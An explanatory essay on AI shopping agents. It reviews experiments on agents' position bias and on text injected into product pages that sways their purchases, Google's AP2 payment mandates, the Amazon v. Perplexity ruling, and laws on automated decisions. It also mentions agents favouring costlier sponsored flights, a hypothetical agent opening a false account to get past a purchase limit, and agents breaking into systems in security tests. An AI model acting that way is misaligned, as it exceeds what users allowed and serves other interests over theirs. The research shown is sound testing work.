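All three models favour products in the top row, but the best position within that row differs by model. For GPT-4.1, moving a product up from the bottom row offset a price increase of about 91%. It would be about equally likely to choose a $10 pad in the bottom row or an otherwise identical $19 pad directly above it, both of which are within the buyer's budget.

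The shop's own recommendation also had a large effect. An "Overall Pick" tag raised a product's chance of selling from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowered the same product's chance from 10% to 8% or 9%. In a real shop, though, the advertiser is usually paying for a better position, which may raise sales far more than the tag lowers them.

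Telling an agent to ignore a product's position doesn't reliably work. Allouah and colleagues added an instruction not to be influenced by position, and it made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, some preferences weakened and another grew. Position still mattered when the agents read a plain ranked list with no images, so the layout of the web page isn't the only cause.

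### The same products after an update

When many people use the same model, its preferences shift many purchases in the same direction. In another test, Allouah and colleagues kept prices and ratings fixed and shuffled the products' positions 1,000 times in each category. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25% of the time. Some products, such as the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers, never sold. The test probably exaggerates how concentrated sales would be in a real market, where buyers would ask for different things and agents would see more than eight products.

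Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release during the study, so Allouah and colleagues could compare the two on the same goods. Although the sellers had done nothing to cause it, a MROCO mouse pad lost 16.5 percentage points of market share, a Kenmore washing machine lost 25.6, and the best-selling toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The model also went from slightly favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row.

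Sellers can also adapt to the agent. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of a randomly chosen Aothia mouse pad, using the pad's real features and its competitors' sales figures. The new title was shorter, added the word "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" closer to the front. The pad's share of purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, by 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4, and by an insignificant 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

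The mouse pad was one of the more extreme cases. Across all categories and models, only a quarter of the rewrites made a significant difference, and the average gain was between about 3 and 6 points. Also, only one of the eight sellers in each category got a new title. If all eight titles had been rewritten the same way, much of the advantage might have disappeared.

### "This product is a best seller!"

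*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies how persuasive text affects what AI agents buy. Its system, ABxLab, intercepts a web page and changes the text before the agent reads it. The agent has two products open in separate tabs and must buy one. ABxLab adds a line to one product's page, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the review site Wirecutter has made it a top pick. Cherep and colleagues ran over 80,000 of these trials on 17 models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4.

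When the products had the same rating and price, these lines raised the chance that GPT-4o would buy a product by an average of 62 percentage points, compared with 56 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53 for GPT-5. The Wirecutter line worked best. ABxLab had made it up, which an agent that sees only the two product pages cannot tell.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much more easily influenced than people. They also gave 30 people the original pairs of products, in which ratings and prices could differ. A higher rating made people only 5 points more likely to choose a product, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It made GPT-5 62 points more likely to choose it. The added lines changed people's choices by about 10 points.

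The comparison is less one-sided than it sounds, because on those original pairs the lines influenced only eight of the 17 models more than they influenced people. The figures of 50 or 60 points come from the matched pairs, which the human participants never saw. When two products have the same price and rating, a claim that one is a best seller may be the only useful information left, and a person might well follow it too. Buying the better-rated of two similarly priced products is also sensible, though Cherep and colleagues point out that customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality.

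The order of the tabs is a better test of bias because it contains no information about the products. GPT-4.1 Nano was about 90 percentage points more likely to buy whichever product it saw first. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 47 points more likely to buy the second when ratings and prices were matched. Order had almost no effect on GPT-5 and o3 for those matched pairs, even though the persuasive lines shifted both models' choices by about 50 points.

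Agents responded strongly to what the buyer told them about herself. Six of the models received short profiles, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts." The second profile almost eliminated the effect of the added lines. But the models tended to follow a stated preference completely rather than weigh it against other considerations. Someone who mentions a tight budget may get the cheaper pad even if another dollar would have bought a much better one.

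### Findings that have probably dated

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by agents using five language models with data on human shoppers. The sessions included the search that ACES leaves out. The agents looked at more products than people do. Like people, they were less likely to inspect a listing further down the page, but the effect was smaller. They also tended to skip the middle of the list, which people don't.

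Once the agents had inspected the products, position affected the final choice mainly when the models were set to a low reasoning effort, meaning that they did little working-out before answering. More effort also made them less likely to neglect the middle positions. Allouah and colleagues had deliberately excluded reasoning models because they expected them to be too slow for shopping, so the large position effects in ACES may apply more to quick, cheap agents than to agents in general. The company that runs a buyer's agent may set the effort, and since more reasoning costs more, it has a reason to keep the effort low for a small purchase such as a $9 mouse pad.

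Simple mistakes have probably also become rarer. In one ACES test, the page showed eight products that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to buy the cheaper one 64% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed only 0.5% of the time. Some of the failing models' explanations included a preference for the "standard" price or a suspected pricing error.

The exact figures for any one model don't predict how an agent on sale in December 2026 will behave, though the differences between models may last longer. A later poster by the ACES team, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues' *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, adds Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and still reports position effects that vary by model. Even those models are about a year old. The update to Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests that a measurement can suddenly go out of date, a good reason to repeat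 these tests whenever a company changes its model.

### What the buyer signs

Before a shop accepts an agent's payment, it will want proof that the buyer allowed the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this through mandates, which are digital records with cryptographic signatures that make any later tampering evident. Originally, an Intent Mandate let an agent buy within stated limits, and a Cart Mandate approved one exact basket. The current version uses a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a linked Payment Mandate for the money. These can be "open", with limits that the agent must respect, or "closed", for a particular purchase.

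If the buyer is present, the agent first finds a pad and fills in the closed mandates. According to Eco's guide to the protocol, the agent then hands them to a "Trusted Surface", a screen with no AI agent behind it, which displays the purchase and collects the buyer's signature. After the payment provider verifies the mandate, the agent passes a payment credential to the shop, and the shop checks that the basket is the one it offered. The separate screen should stop an agent from telling the buyer about a $9 pad while paying for an $18 one.

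If the buyer won't be present for the purchase, she signs open mandates beforehand that set limits on it. The agent then "autonomously assembles a Checkout it believes fulfills the assigned task", according to AP2. It chooses an open mandate whose limits fit the purchase and completes the payment without asking her to sign again.

How much she has decided by then depends on the limits. Under *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a mandate can set a maximum price, acceptable shops or products, timing and an expiry date. The payment processor Worldline gives the example of someone who wants a particular limited-edition pair of sneakers from a particular shop, the moment they go on sale, for less than €250. That customer has made nearly every choice, and the agent only has to buy the sneakers quickly. By contrast, hundreds of products could fit a mandate for "a good mouse pad under $20" from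 any shop, so the agent chooses the product, even though the customer's signature is just as valid.

A mandate is therefore good evidence of what the buyer authorised, but not of what she chose. The receipts can help settle whether the agent kept to its limits. Who should be liable if it didn't is a separate question, and Amazon's lawsuit over a shopping agent has already brought related questions before a court. AP2 leaves the product catalogue and shopping details to other protocols, so a mandate and a receipt may not show which pads the agent rejected, or whether it looked at any others. Finding that out would require a separate log of the listings, much as an employer needs to keep rejected applications to find out what its screening software missed.

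### When the agent asks before paying

AI agents that can make payments are now ordinary commercial products. In June 2026, Visa built its payment network into ChatGPT, so the chatbot can shop and pay at potentially any merchant that takes Visa, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's earlier attempt, Instant Checkout, made too many errors, and few merchants adopted it because OpenAI charged them a fee.

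Fortune describes the chatbot as able to complete purchases independently, but Beeble, a technology blog, reports that most purchases still need a final tap on the phone, where the buyer sees the item, the price and the merchant. Beeble also reports that users must set spending limits, for example $200 per transaction. A blog is a weak source for how a payment system works, and "most" means that some purchases may go through without a tap.

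OpenAI also promised in July 2025 that its ChatGPT agent would ask permission before "actions of consequence". That product is no longer available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, which directs users to newer products. Someone who relied on the promise would have to check whether it still holds for them.

The same goes for OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, two personal agents on sale in late 2026. An agent might ask before every payment, only above a certain amount, or only the first time it uses a shop, and the difference matters a lot to users who have connected a bank card. They can find out which it does by setting a low limit and having the agent make a few cheap purchases, including one at a shop they have never used. Repeating the test after an update would be wise.

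An agent that always asks for approval may still leave the buyer with little to decide. In The Guardian's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*, independent analyst Burns accepts that a system can require approval, but asks, "what goes into the process of that system finding the products?" A buyer who sees only an $18 pad and an approval button can refuse the pad, but she can't choose the $9 one because she doesn't know about it. Her approval would mean much more if the screen showed both pads and the reason for the agent's choice.

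### Has the buyer already decided?

Someone who asks an AI agent for a good mouse pad under $20 and gets one may reasonably feel that she made the decision. She didn't care which pad she got and wanted to avoid comparing them. People have long delegated to other people this way. When a human agent asked to send a letter overnight picks UPS over the Postal Service, few senders would complain that they had lost control.

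The experiments partly support her. The three main models in ACES never broke a stated budget, and ABxLab's agents followed stated preferences almost too faithfully, so buyers can usually get what they care about by mentioning it. Human shoppers are also biased towards the top of the page, and in Wadi and Ma's comparison they neglected the lower listings more than the agents did.

But the agent's choice also affects manufacturers. Suppose 100,000 people had each bought a $15 mouse pad through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the update moved 16.5% of those sales away from MROCO. The company would have lost 16,500 sales, worth $247,500. Every buyer would still have received a decent pad within her budget, so none of them would have a reason to complain or even notice. Yet no buyer would have chosen to move that money from MROCO to other manufacturers.

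Human shoppers also buy things for bad reasons, but they differ from one another and don't all change their habits on the same day. A quirk in a popular model affects every purchase it makes. It also gives sellers a reason to spend money on product titles that suit the model, which doesn't improve the mouse pads.

Buyers can lose out as well if the agent also serves someone else's interests. Drecksler, in *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options*, describes a study from Princeton and the University of Washington that tested 23 language models on booking flights. Fifteen of them favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases. This seems to contradict ACES, where the "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to choose a product. A likely explanation is that the ads in ACES belonged to a shop unconnected to the agent, while in the flight study the platform providing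 the advice had interests that conflicted with the user's.

The Guardian reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once suggested a 2% fee on sales made through another of its tools. Such a fee would bring in 18 cents on the $9 pad and 36 cents on the $18 one. Both sums are tiny, but the company would earn twice as much whenever its agent preferred the expensive pad. Stating a budget may also reveal how much a buyer would pay. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) argues that sellers can work this out from the way her agent describes her.

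You can find out how much of a purchase the buyer decided by giving the same request to several agents and shuffling the listings each time. If the agents all choose the same sneakers, the request determined the purchase. If they choose five different mouse pads, all under $20, the buyer decided to buy a mouse pad and the agents decided which one.

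## A court rules that a shopping agent is a tool

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026, a US appeals court called a shopping agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The agent is part of Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, and Amazon had sued to keep the agent out of its shop. The judges concluded that when a user sends the agent to buy a mouse pad on Amazon, the user enters Amazon's computers, not Perplexity, but they did not consider who chose the mouse pad.

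### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet, like Google Chrome, runs on the user's computer. Its AI agent, the Assistant, is optional. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes how the parts communicate. Suppose the user is logged in to Amazon and asks for a mouse pad.

1. Her browser requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon's servers send it to her computer.
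2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which listing to open.
4. The Assistant follows the instruction in her browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore tell the Assistant where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers themselves.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its shop. A website can usually recognise a browser by its user-agent string, a short text sent with each request. Perplexity chose not to use one that would identify the Assistant. According to HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence for lawsuits, Amazon's complaint alleges that Comet used Chrome's string instead. Amazon's technical blocks worked only at first. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter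 on 31 October 2025 and sued on 4 November. Perplexity responded to the letter with a blog post called "Bullying Is Not Innovation".

Amazon says it is worried about the security of customers' accounts and about a worse shopping experience. Perplexity says Amazon is worried about advertising, because an agent that buys the mouse pad and leaves doesn't look at the ads. Both explanations may well be true.

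### The injunction of March 2026

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". It is a criminal law, but a company that has lost at least $5,000 can also sue under it. Amazon sued under the CFAA and California's counterpart to it.

On 9 March Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the outcome of the case. She relied on a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A company called Power Ventures had kept using Facebook through Facebook members' accounts, with their permission, after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that it needed Facebook's permission as well, and Chesney applied the same reasoning to Perplexity. Her order would have barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems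 and required the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, complains that Chesney never considered whether an AI agent is more like a browser or like a human assistant who borrows the user's login. The complaint is fair, because the answer affects whose permission counts. If the agent is like a browser, the user's own right to be on Amazon should be enough. If it is more like a human assistant, Amazon can refuse it access even though the user sent it.

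### Who "whoever" is

Judge Milan Smith wrote the August opinion for a unanimous three-judge panel. He took the meaning of "access" from a 2021 Supreme Court case, *Van Buren v. United States*, where it means entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's, since only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers. Perplexity could still have entered through the Assistant, and Amazon argued that it had. Amazon said the Assistant proceeds on its own, like an efficient human shopper, while Perplexity's servers direct what it does.

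Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has entered Amazon's computers. The comparison is reasonable for the question before the court, because both programs work through the customer's own browser. But it is a poor guide to who selects the product, because Safari fills in an address the customer supplied earlier, while the Assistant may pick a listing she has never seen.

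The judges agreed with Perplexity. They read "whoever" in the CFAA to mean a person, and the Assistant is not one. They concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

The much-quoted sentence about a tool ruled out only the Assistant as the party that entered Amazon's servers. The definition of "whoever" that the judges cited includes corporations, so the user and Perplexity were both still candidates. The judges ruled out Perplexity because the requests to Amazon came from the user's browser, and because sending instructions to the Assistant did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers.

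The judges also had reason to be cautious because courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, a principle called the rule of lenity. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, its users might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to make criminals of people who use an AI browser to shop.

The ruling is less convincing on California's law, which also covers someone who causes a computer to be accessed. The judges decided that this claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, because the focus is still on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. But when Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions on which listing to open, the servers seem to be at least part of the cause of the browser's next request.

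Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges either. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that they considered the alleged damage to the shopping experience rather abstract, and expected users to hold the Assistant responsible for it, since those users had chosen it.

### An undefined line

The judges kept their ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as under tort law, which covers civil wrongs like negligence. They left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the judges did not need to rule on whether Perplexity lacked authorization. Because the case was at an early stage, they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

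The most important limit on the ruling is that, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that meant Perplexity itself was entering Amazon's servers. The judges didn't say how much control that would take. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law, objects that a software company becomes the responsible party once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line". He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs. He also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company that, as he understands it, supplied ticket brokers with buying software and helped them run it. It is hard to tell whether Perplexity does less for its users than that company did for the brokers.

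The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents visit. Ropes & Gray, another firm, also considers it safer for the user's device to remain the point of contact with those sites. The advice is sensible, but a company could follow it without giving users any more say in what their agents do.

Many agents already run somewhere other than the customer's computer. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which used "its own virtual computer." Wu thinks this makes where the software runs too unstable a test, and would instead ask whom the agent is acting for. An agent that does what its user asked would share the user's right to be on the site, unless the website showed that the agent's company was using the visit for its own purposes.

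Wu's test has the advantage that a company can't change the result by moving a browser from one computer to another, but it would still leave difficult cases. Suppose an agent buys a mouse pad under $20, as its user asked, but chooses an $18 one because the maker pays the agent's developer a commission. The agent is then running an errand for both its user and its developer.

### Amazon's second attempt

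On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Yona, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, 2026). Amazon argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may use their sites (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). It also warned the court against letting the ruling "occupy the field" when there was so little other case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court refused the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

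Amazon's lawsuit continues before Chesney. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's amended complaint alleges Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. If true, this could matter a lot, because the ruling depends on a description of which computer contacts which. Amazon has also blocked Meta's agent Muse.

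### Who chose the product

Even if the description is right, knowing who accessed a computer isn't enough to determine who chose what to buy. The sneakers and mouse pad examples in the previous section show that the two can vary separately.

| What the user asks for | Where the agent's browser runs | Who accesses Amazon | Who chooses the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact pair of sneakers | Her own computer | The user | The user |
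| A good mouse pad under $20 | Her own computer | The user | Mostly the agent |
| One exact pair of sneakers | The developer's servers | Undecided, perhaps the developer | The user |
| A good mouse pad under $20 | The developer's servers | Undecided, perhaps the developer | Mostly the agent |

If the developer moves the browser to its own servers, that may change who accesses Amazon, but the agent could still pick the same pad for the same reasons. More precise instructions from the user change who chooses the pad, but the same computer still sends the requests to Amazon.

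A long instruction can also leave part of the choice to the agent. McCarthy gives the example of a shopper who wants a toaster for under $100 with wide slots, at least 1,000 reviews and a rating of 4.7 or higher. She has made those choices herself, but she also tells the agent to avoid products with an "obvious fake-review pattern" and to prefer two slots unless a four-slice model is "clearly better". If one toaster is "clearly superior", the agent should buy it. Otherwise it should put the best one in the basket for her to review.

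The agent has to judge what counts as fake, better and superior. The last judgement matters most because it determines whether she gets to review the purchase. Given the same instructions, an easily convinced agent would buy a toaster at once, while a more hesitant one would come back to her first. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, she would be the one accessing Amazon in both cases.

The judges had to apply a law against hacking and had no reason to consider how anyone compares products, and their ruling may well be right for that purpose. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported Perplexity in court, welcomed it as a win for user control, journalism and research, because people who study online platforms also use software to automate their access. The ruling becomes misleading only if someone cites it to show that an agent's users make the decisions.

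### The case for saying "tool"

Accountability is a better reason than this ruling to call the AI a tool. If people get used to saying that the AI decided, companies may start to blame the AI, which nobody can punish. Calling it a tool reminds people to look for the person or company responsible for it.

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, makes a broader case for calling AI a tool, which she says keeps a human "at the helm". She is responding to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said that AI is an agent because it can make decisions by itself. Margaryan argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention and be able to reflect on itself, which current machines can't do. She objects that describing AI as a rival takes agency from individuals and gives it to machines, or more accurately to the people who design and control them.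 She also rejects calling AI a collaborator, partly because critics say that real collaboration requires partners who can bear moral responsibility.

Pope Leo XIV raised a related concern with AI scientists on 30 October 2026, warning that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, October 2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

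An airline tried something like this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought tickets and later applied, but Air Canada refused because another page of its website ruled out refunds after travel.

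Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

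This is good evidence that companies will try to distance themselves from their software when it makes an expensive mistake. But it is only one small claim, the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the airline lost.

### Liability without the word

Air Canada would probably have lost if a human clerk had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, even though a clerk isn't a tool and chooses what to say. The tribunal could therefore hold the airline fully liable without settling whether the chatbot decided anything. It noted that Air Canada had provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and it didn't need any to reach its conclusion.

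The Pope's warning is also compatible with saying that the system chose the mouse pad. He objected to giving AI systems legal personhood, and choosing a product gives the system no rights or duties. Margaryan would resist the word "decision" because she ties it to intention, but a company can be responsible for what a machine selects even if the machine has no intentions.

Insisting that a person decided can even make responsibility harder to establish when the law requires intention. The CFAA covers only intentional access. When AI agents broke into real companies' systems during security tests in 2026, no human had decided to break in. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* gives this as one reason most observers doubt that the AI companies violated the CFAA, though it says they could still be liable for how they configured their tests. Wu cites a better approach by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and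 Jack Balkin, who would hold the people and companies that use AI programs to objective standards of conduct, because the programs have no intentions. A court would ask whether the company took the care it should have taken, whatever anyone intended.

Calling an AI system a tool also doesn't always imply that the company behind it is responsible. Air Canada ran its own chatbot, so calling the chatbot a tool made the airline responsible. But Perplexity supplies its agent to other people, so calling the agent a tool implies that the customer is responsible. Workday similarly says that employers decide whom to reject. A company that wants to avoid blame may therefore prefer to say "it acted on its own" if it operates the system, and "it's only a tool" if it sells the system to somebody else.

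Techdirt, which welcomes the Perplexity ruling, makes the same point about users. Since the user is the one accessing the website, a shop that wants to get rid of agents now knows to pursue the user. The judges wanted to protect users from criminal charges, but that doesn't prevent civil claims or threatening letters. Amazon's terms already allow it to close the accounts of customers who use agents against its rules. Wu finds no sign in the court record that Amazon has done this to anyone using the Assistant. Techdirt suspects that the risk of a public backlash may be all that stops companies like Amazon from going after users.

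Closing an account because its owner used a forbidden agent may be harsh, but she did choose to use it. It would be harder to justify blaming her for how the agent did its task. Suppose a shop limits a discounted mouse pad to one per customer, and she asks her agent for two. The agent hits the limit, opens a second account in her husband's name and buys another. If the agent is simply her tool, she has opened a false account, even though she may not have known about the limit.

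She might also struggle to prove what happened. HaystackID points out that the records of an agent's work may be divided between the user's device, her account and the AI company's servers. Comet's screenshots and instructions pass through Perplexity's servers, so the company may know much more than she does about why the agent did something. It makes little sense to hold her solely responsible when she made the fewest choices and has the fewest records.

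A defender of the word "tool" can reply that manufacturers are also responsible for defective tools. If a chain flies off a chainsaw in normal use, the injured person can sue the maker. That would help with the false account if a court accepted that an agent that evades a purchase limit is defective. It helps less with ordinary choices, because an agent isn't defective when it chooses the $18 pad over the $9 one or buys a toaster without checking with the user first.

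### Microsoft's two descriptions

Microsoft has recently described AI in both ways. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and that a revised version is expected to guide development from 2027.

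A month later its chief executive, Satya Nadella, advised companies to treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026).

The code comes close to describing AI as a tool, while an insider makes choices on the company's behalf, sometimes bad ones. The two are compatible, because the code sets out how Microsoft wants its models to behave and Nadella's advice is about what to do in case they don't. Like the old IBM sentence about management decisions, the code is a rule, not a description. Microsoft hadn't trained any model on the draft, so it isn't evidence of how the company's current models behave.

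Nadella's description is more useful for a company that uses AI agents. A bank limits which accounts a new employee can open, records what she does and asks a second person to approve large payments. A hammer doesn't need these controls because it doesn't make choices. If the employee sends £50,000 to the wrong customer, the bank can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that she made the decision. The bank could supervise an AI agent in much the same way, and it would be just as responsible for the agent's mistakes.

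## How statutes define an automated decision

A bank that lets an AI agent refuse someone a loan is responsible for the refusal. But the customer's right to an explanation, or to have a person review the case, often depends on whether the law counts the refusal as an automated decision. In Britain and California, that depends mainly on what a person did before the decision took effect, while in Colorado and the EU it depends on how much the software influenced the outcome. A hiring system can therefore be covered by one kind of law but not the other.

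### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22, the provision behind the SCHUFA case, through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under section 80, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

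The old Article 22 banned most decisions of this kind. Companies may now make them if they inform the person, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records.

The new articles don't define "meaningful". Ministers can specify which cases count without a new Act, by making regulations that Parliament has to approve. Those regulations could require a reviewer to open every file, or they could accept a manager's signature.

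The same section sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would fall outside this definition if an officer could have stepped in, even if the officer never looked at it. If this test applied to hiring, an employer could avoid the rules by giving a manager a dashboard for accepting or rejecting the system's decisions.

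The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains how the regulator interprets the main test for automated decision-making (ADM), but it is only a draft, dated 31 March 2026. The ICO's *List of guidance in development* gave "Winter 2026" as the date for the final version. The new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still called the guidance "forthcoming". Employers have therefore had to follow the new law for months with only a draft explanation of its central term.

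The draft defines "decision" broadly as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis", which may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. A shop that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, and its system only applies the rule. A lettings platform that weighs a prospective tenant's payment behaviour and ratings from past landlords makes a decision about her. Even a video service's choice of what to recommend counts as a decision, though usually not a significant one.

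In another of the ICO's examples, an insurer's risk score is profiling, and the automated decision comes when the insurer bases the premium on the score without meaningful human involvement. Under the SCHUFA ruling, by contrast, the score itself could count as a decision. A borrower refused credit in Britain may therefore find it harder than one in the EU to get an explanation from the credit agency.

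To count as meaningfully involved, a reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system's limitations and take the relevant data into account. She should review every person's case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some cases unreviewed. The ICO also expects the organisation to keep a record of what the reviewer did.

### California's narrower second attempt

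California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), first proposed a much wider test. Its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that would "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", meaning that someone used the technology's output as "a key factor". The draft would have covered a tool that ranked applicants if a recruiter relied heavily on the ranking, even if she read every application.

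One commenter told the CPPA that nobody would naturally call a decision automated when, for example, a business consults a review website's algorithm before choosing a plumber. That is a fair point about the word "automated", but a weaker argument against giving people rights, since a plumber ranked low in the results may have lost the job because of the algorithm, whether or not the decision is called automated.

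The final definition, which the CPPA restates in its replies to comments, is narrower. To be covered, technology that processes personal data must now replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. The regulations define "substantially replace" as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A human reviewer counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The main duties apply to decisions about loans, housing, education, work and health care. Businesses already using the technology for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027, according to a National Law Review report published before the rules were final.

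In practice, this is close to the British test. California is firmer in one respect, because its regulations set the conditions for a human reviewer, while Britain's conditions are still in draft guidance. The CPPA also removed its references to artificial intelligence. One commenter feared that companies would now claim their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt, but the agency answered that the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition. A lender that uses a simple points formula therefore can't avoid the rules by showing that the formula isn't AI.

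### "Materially influence" in Colorado and the EU

Colorado repealed its AI Act in May 2026 and replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines automated decision-making technology broadly. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the term includes rankings and scores used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The bill then singles out technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision", meaning one about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. It protects job applicants who live in Colorado. A system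 can materially influence a decision that a person makes, so an employer can't avoid this test merely by having a recruiter make the final decision.

The EU AI Act uses almost the same phrase to exempt systems from its high-risk rules. Its list of high-risk uses includes software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past human decisions, or prepare for an assessment. Software that puts CVs into a common format would probably qualify, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

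Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or override an output, and stop the system. The EU therefore requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whereas in Britain and California a human reviewer's involvement can take a system outside the rules on automated decisions.

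These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

### One hiring system under all four laws

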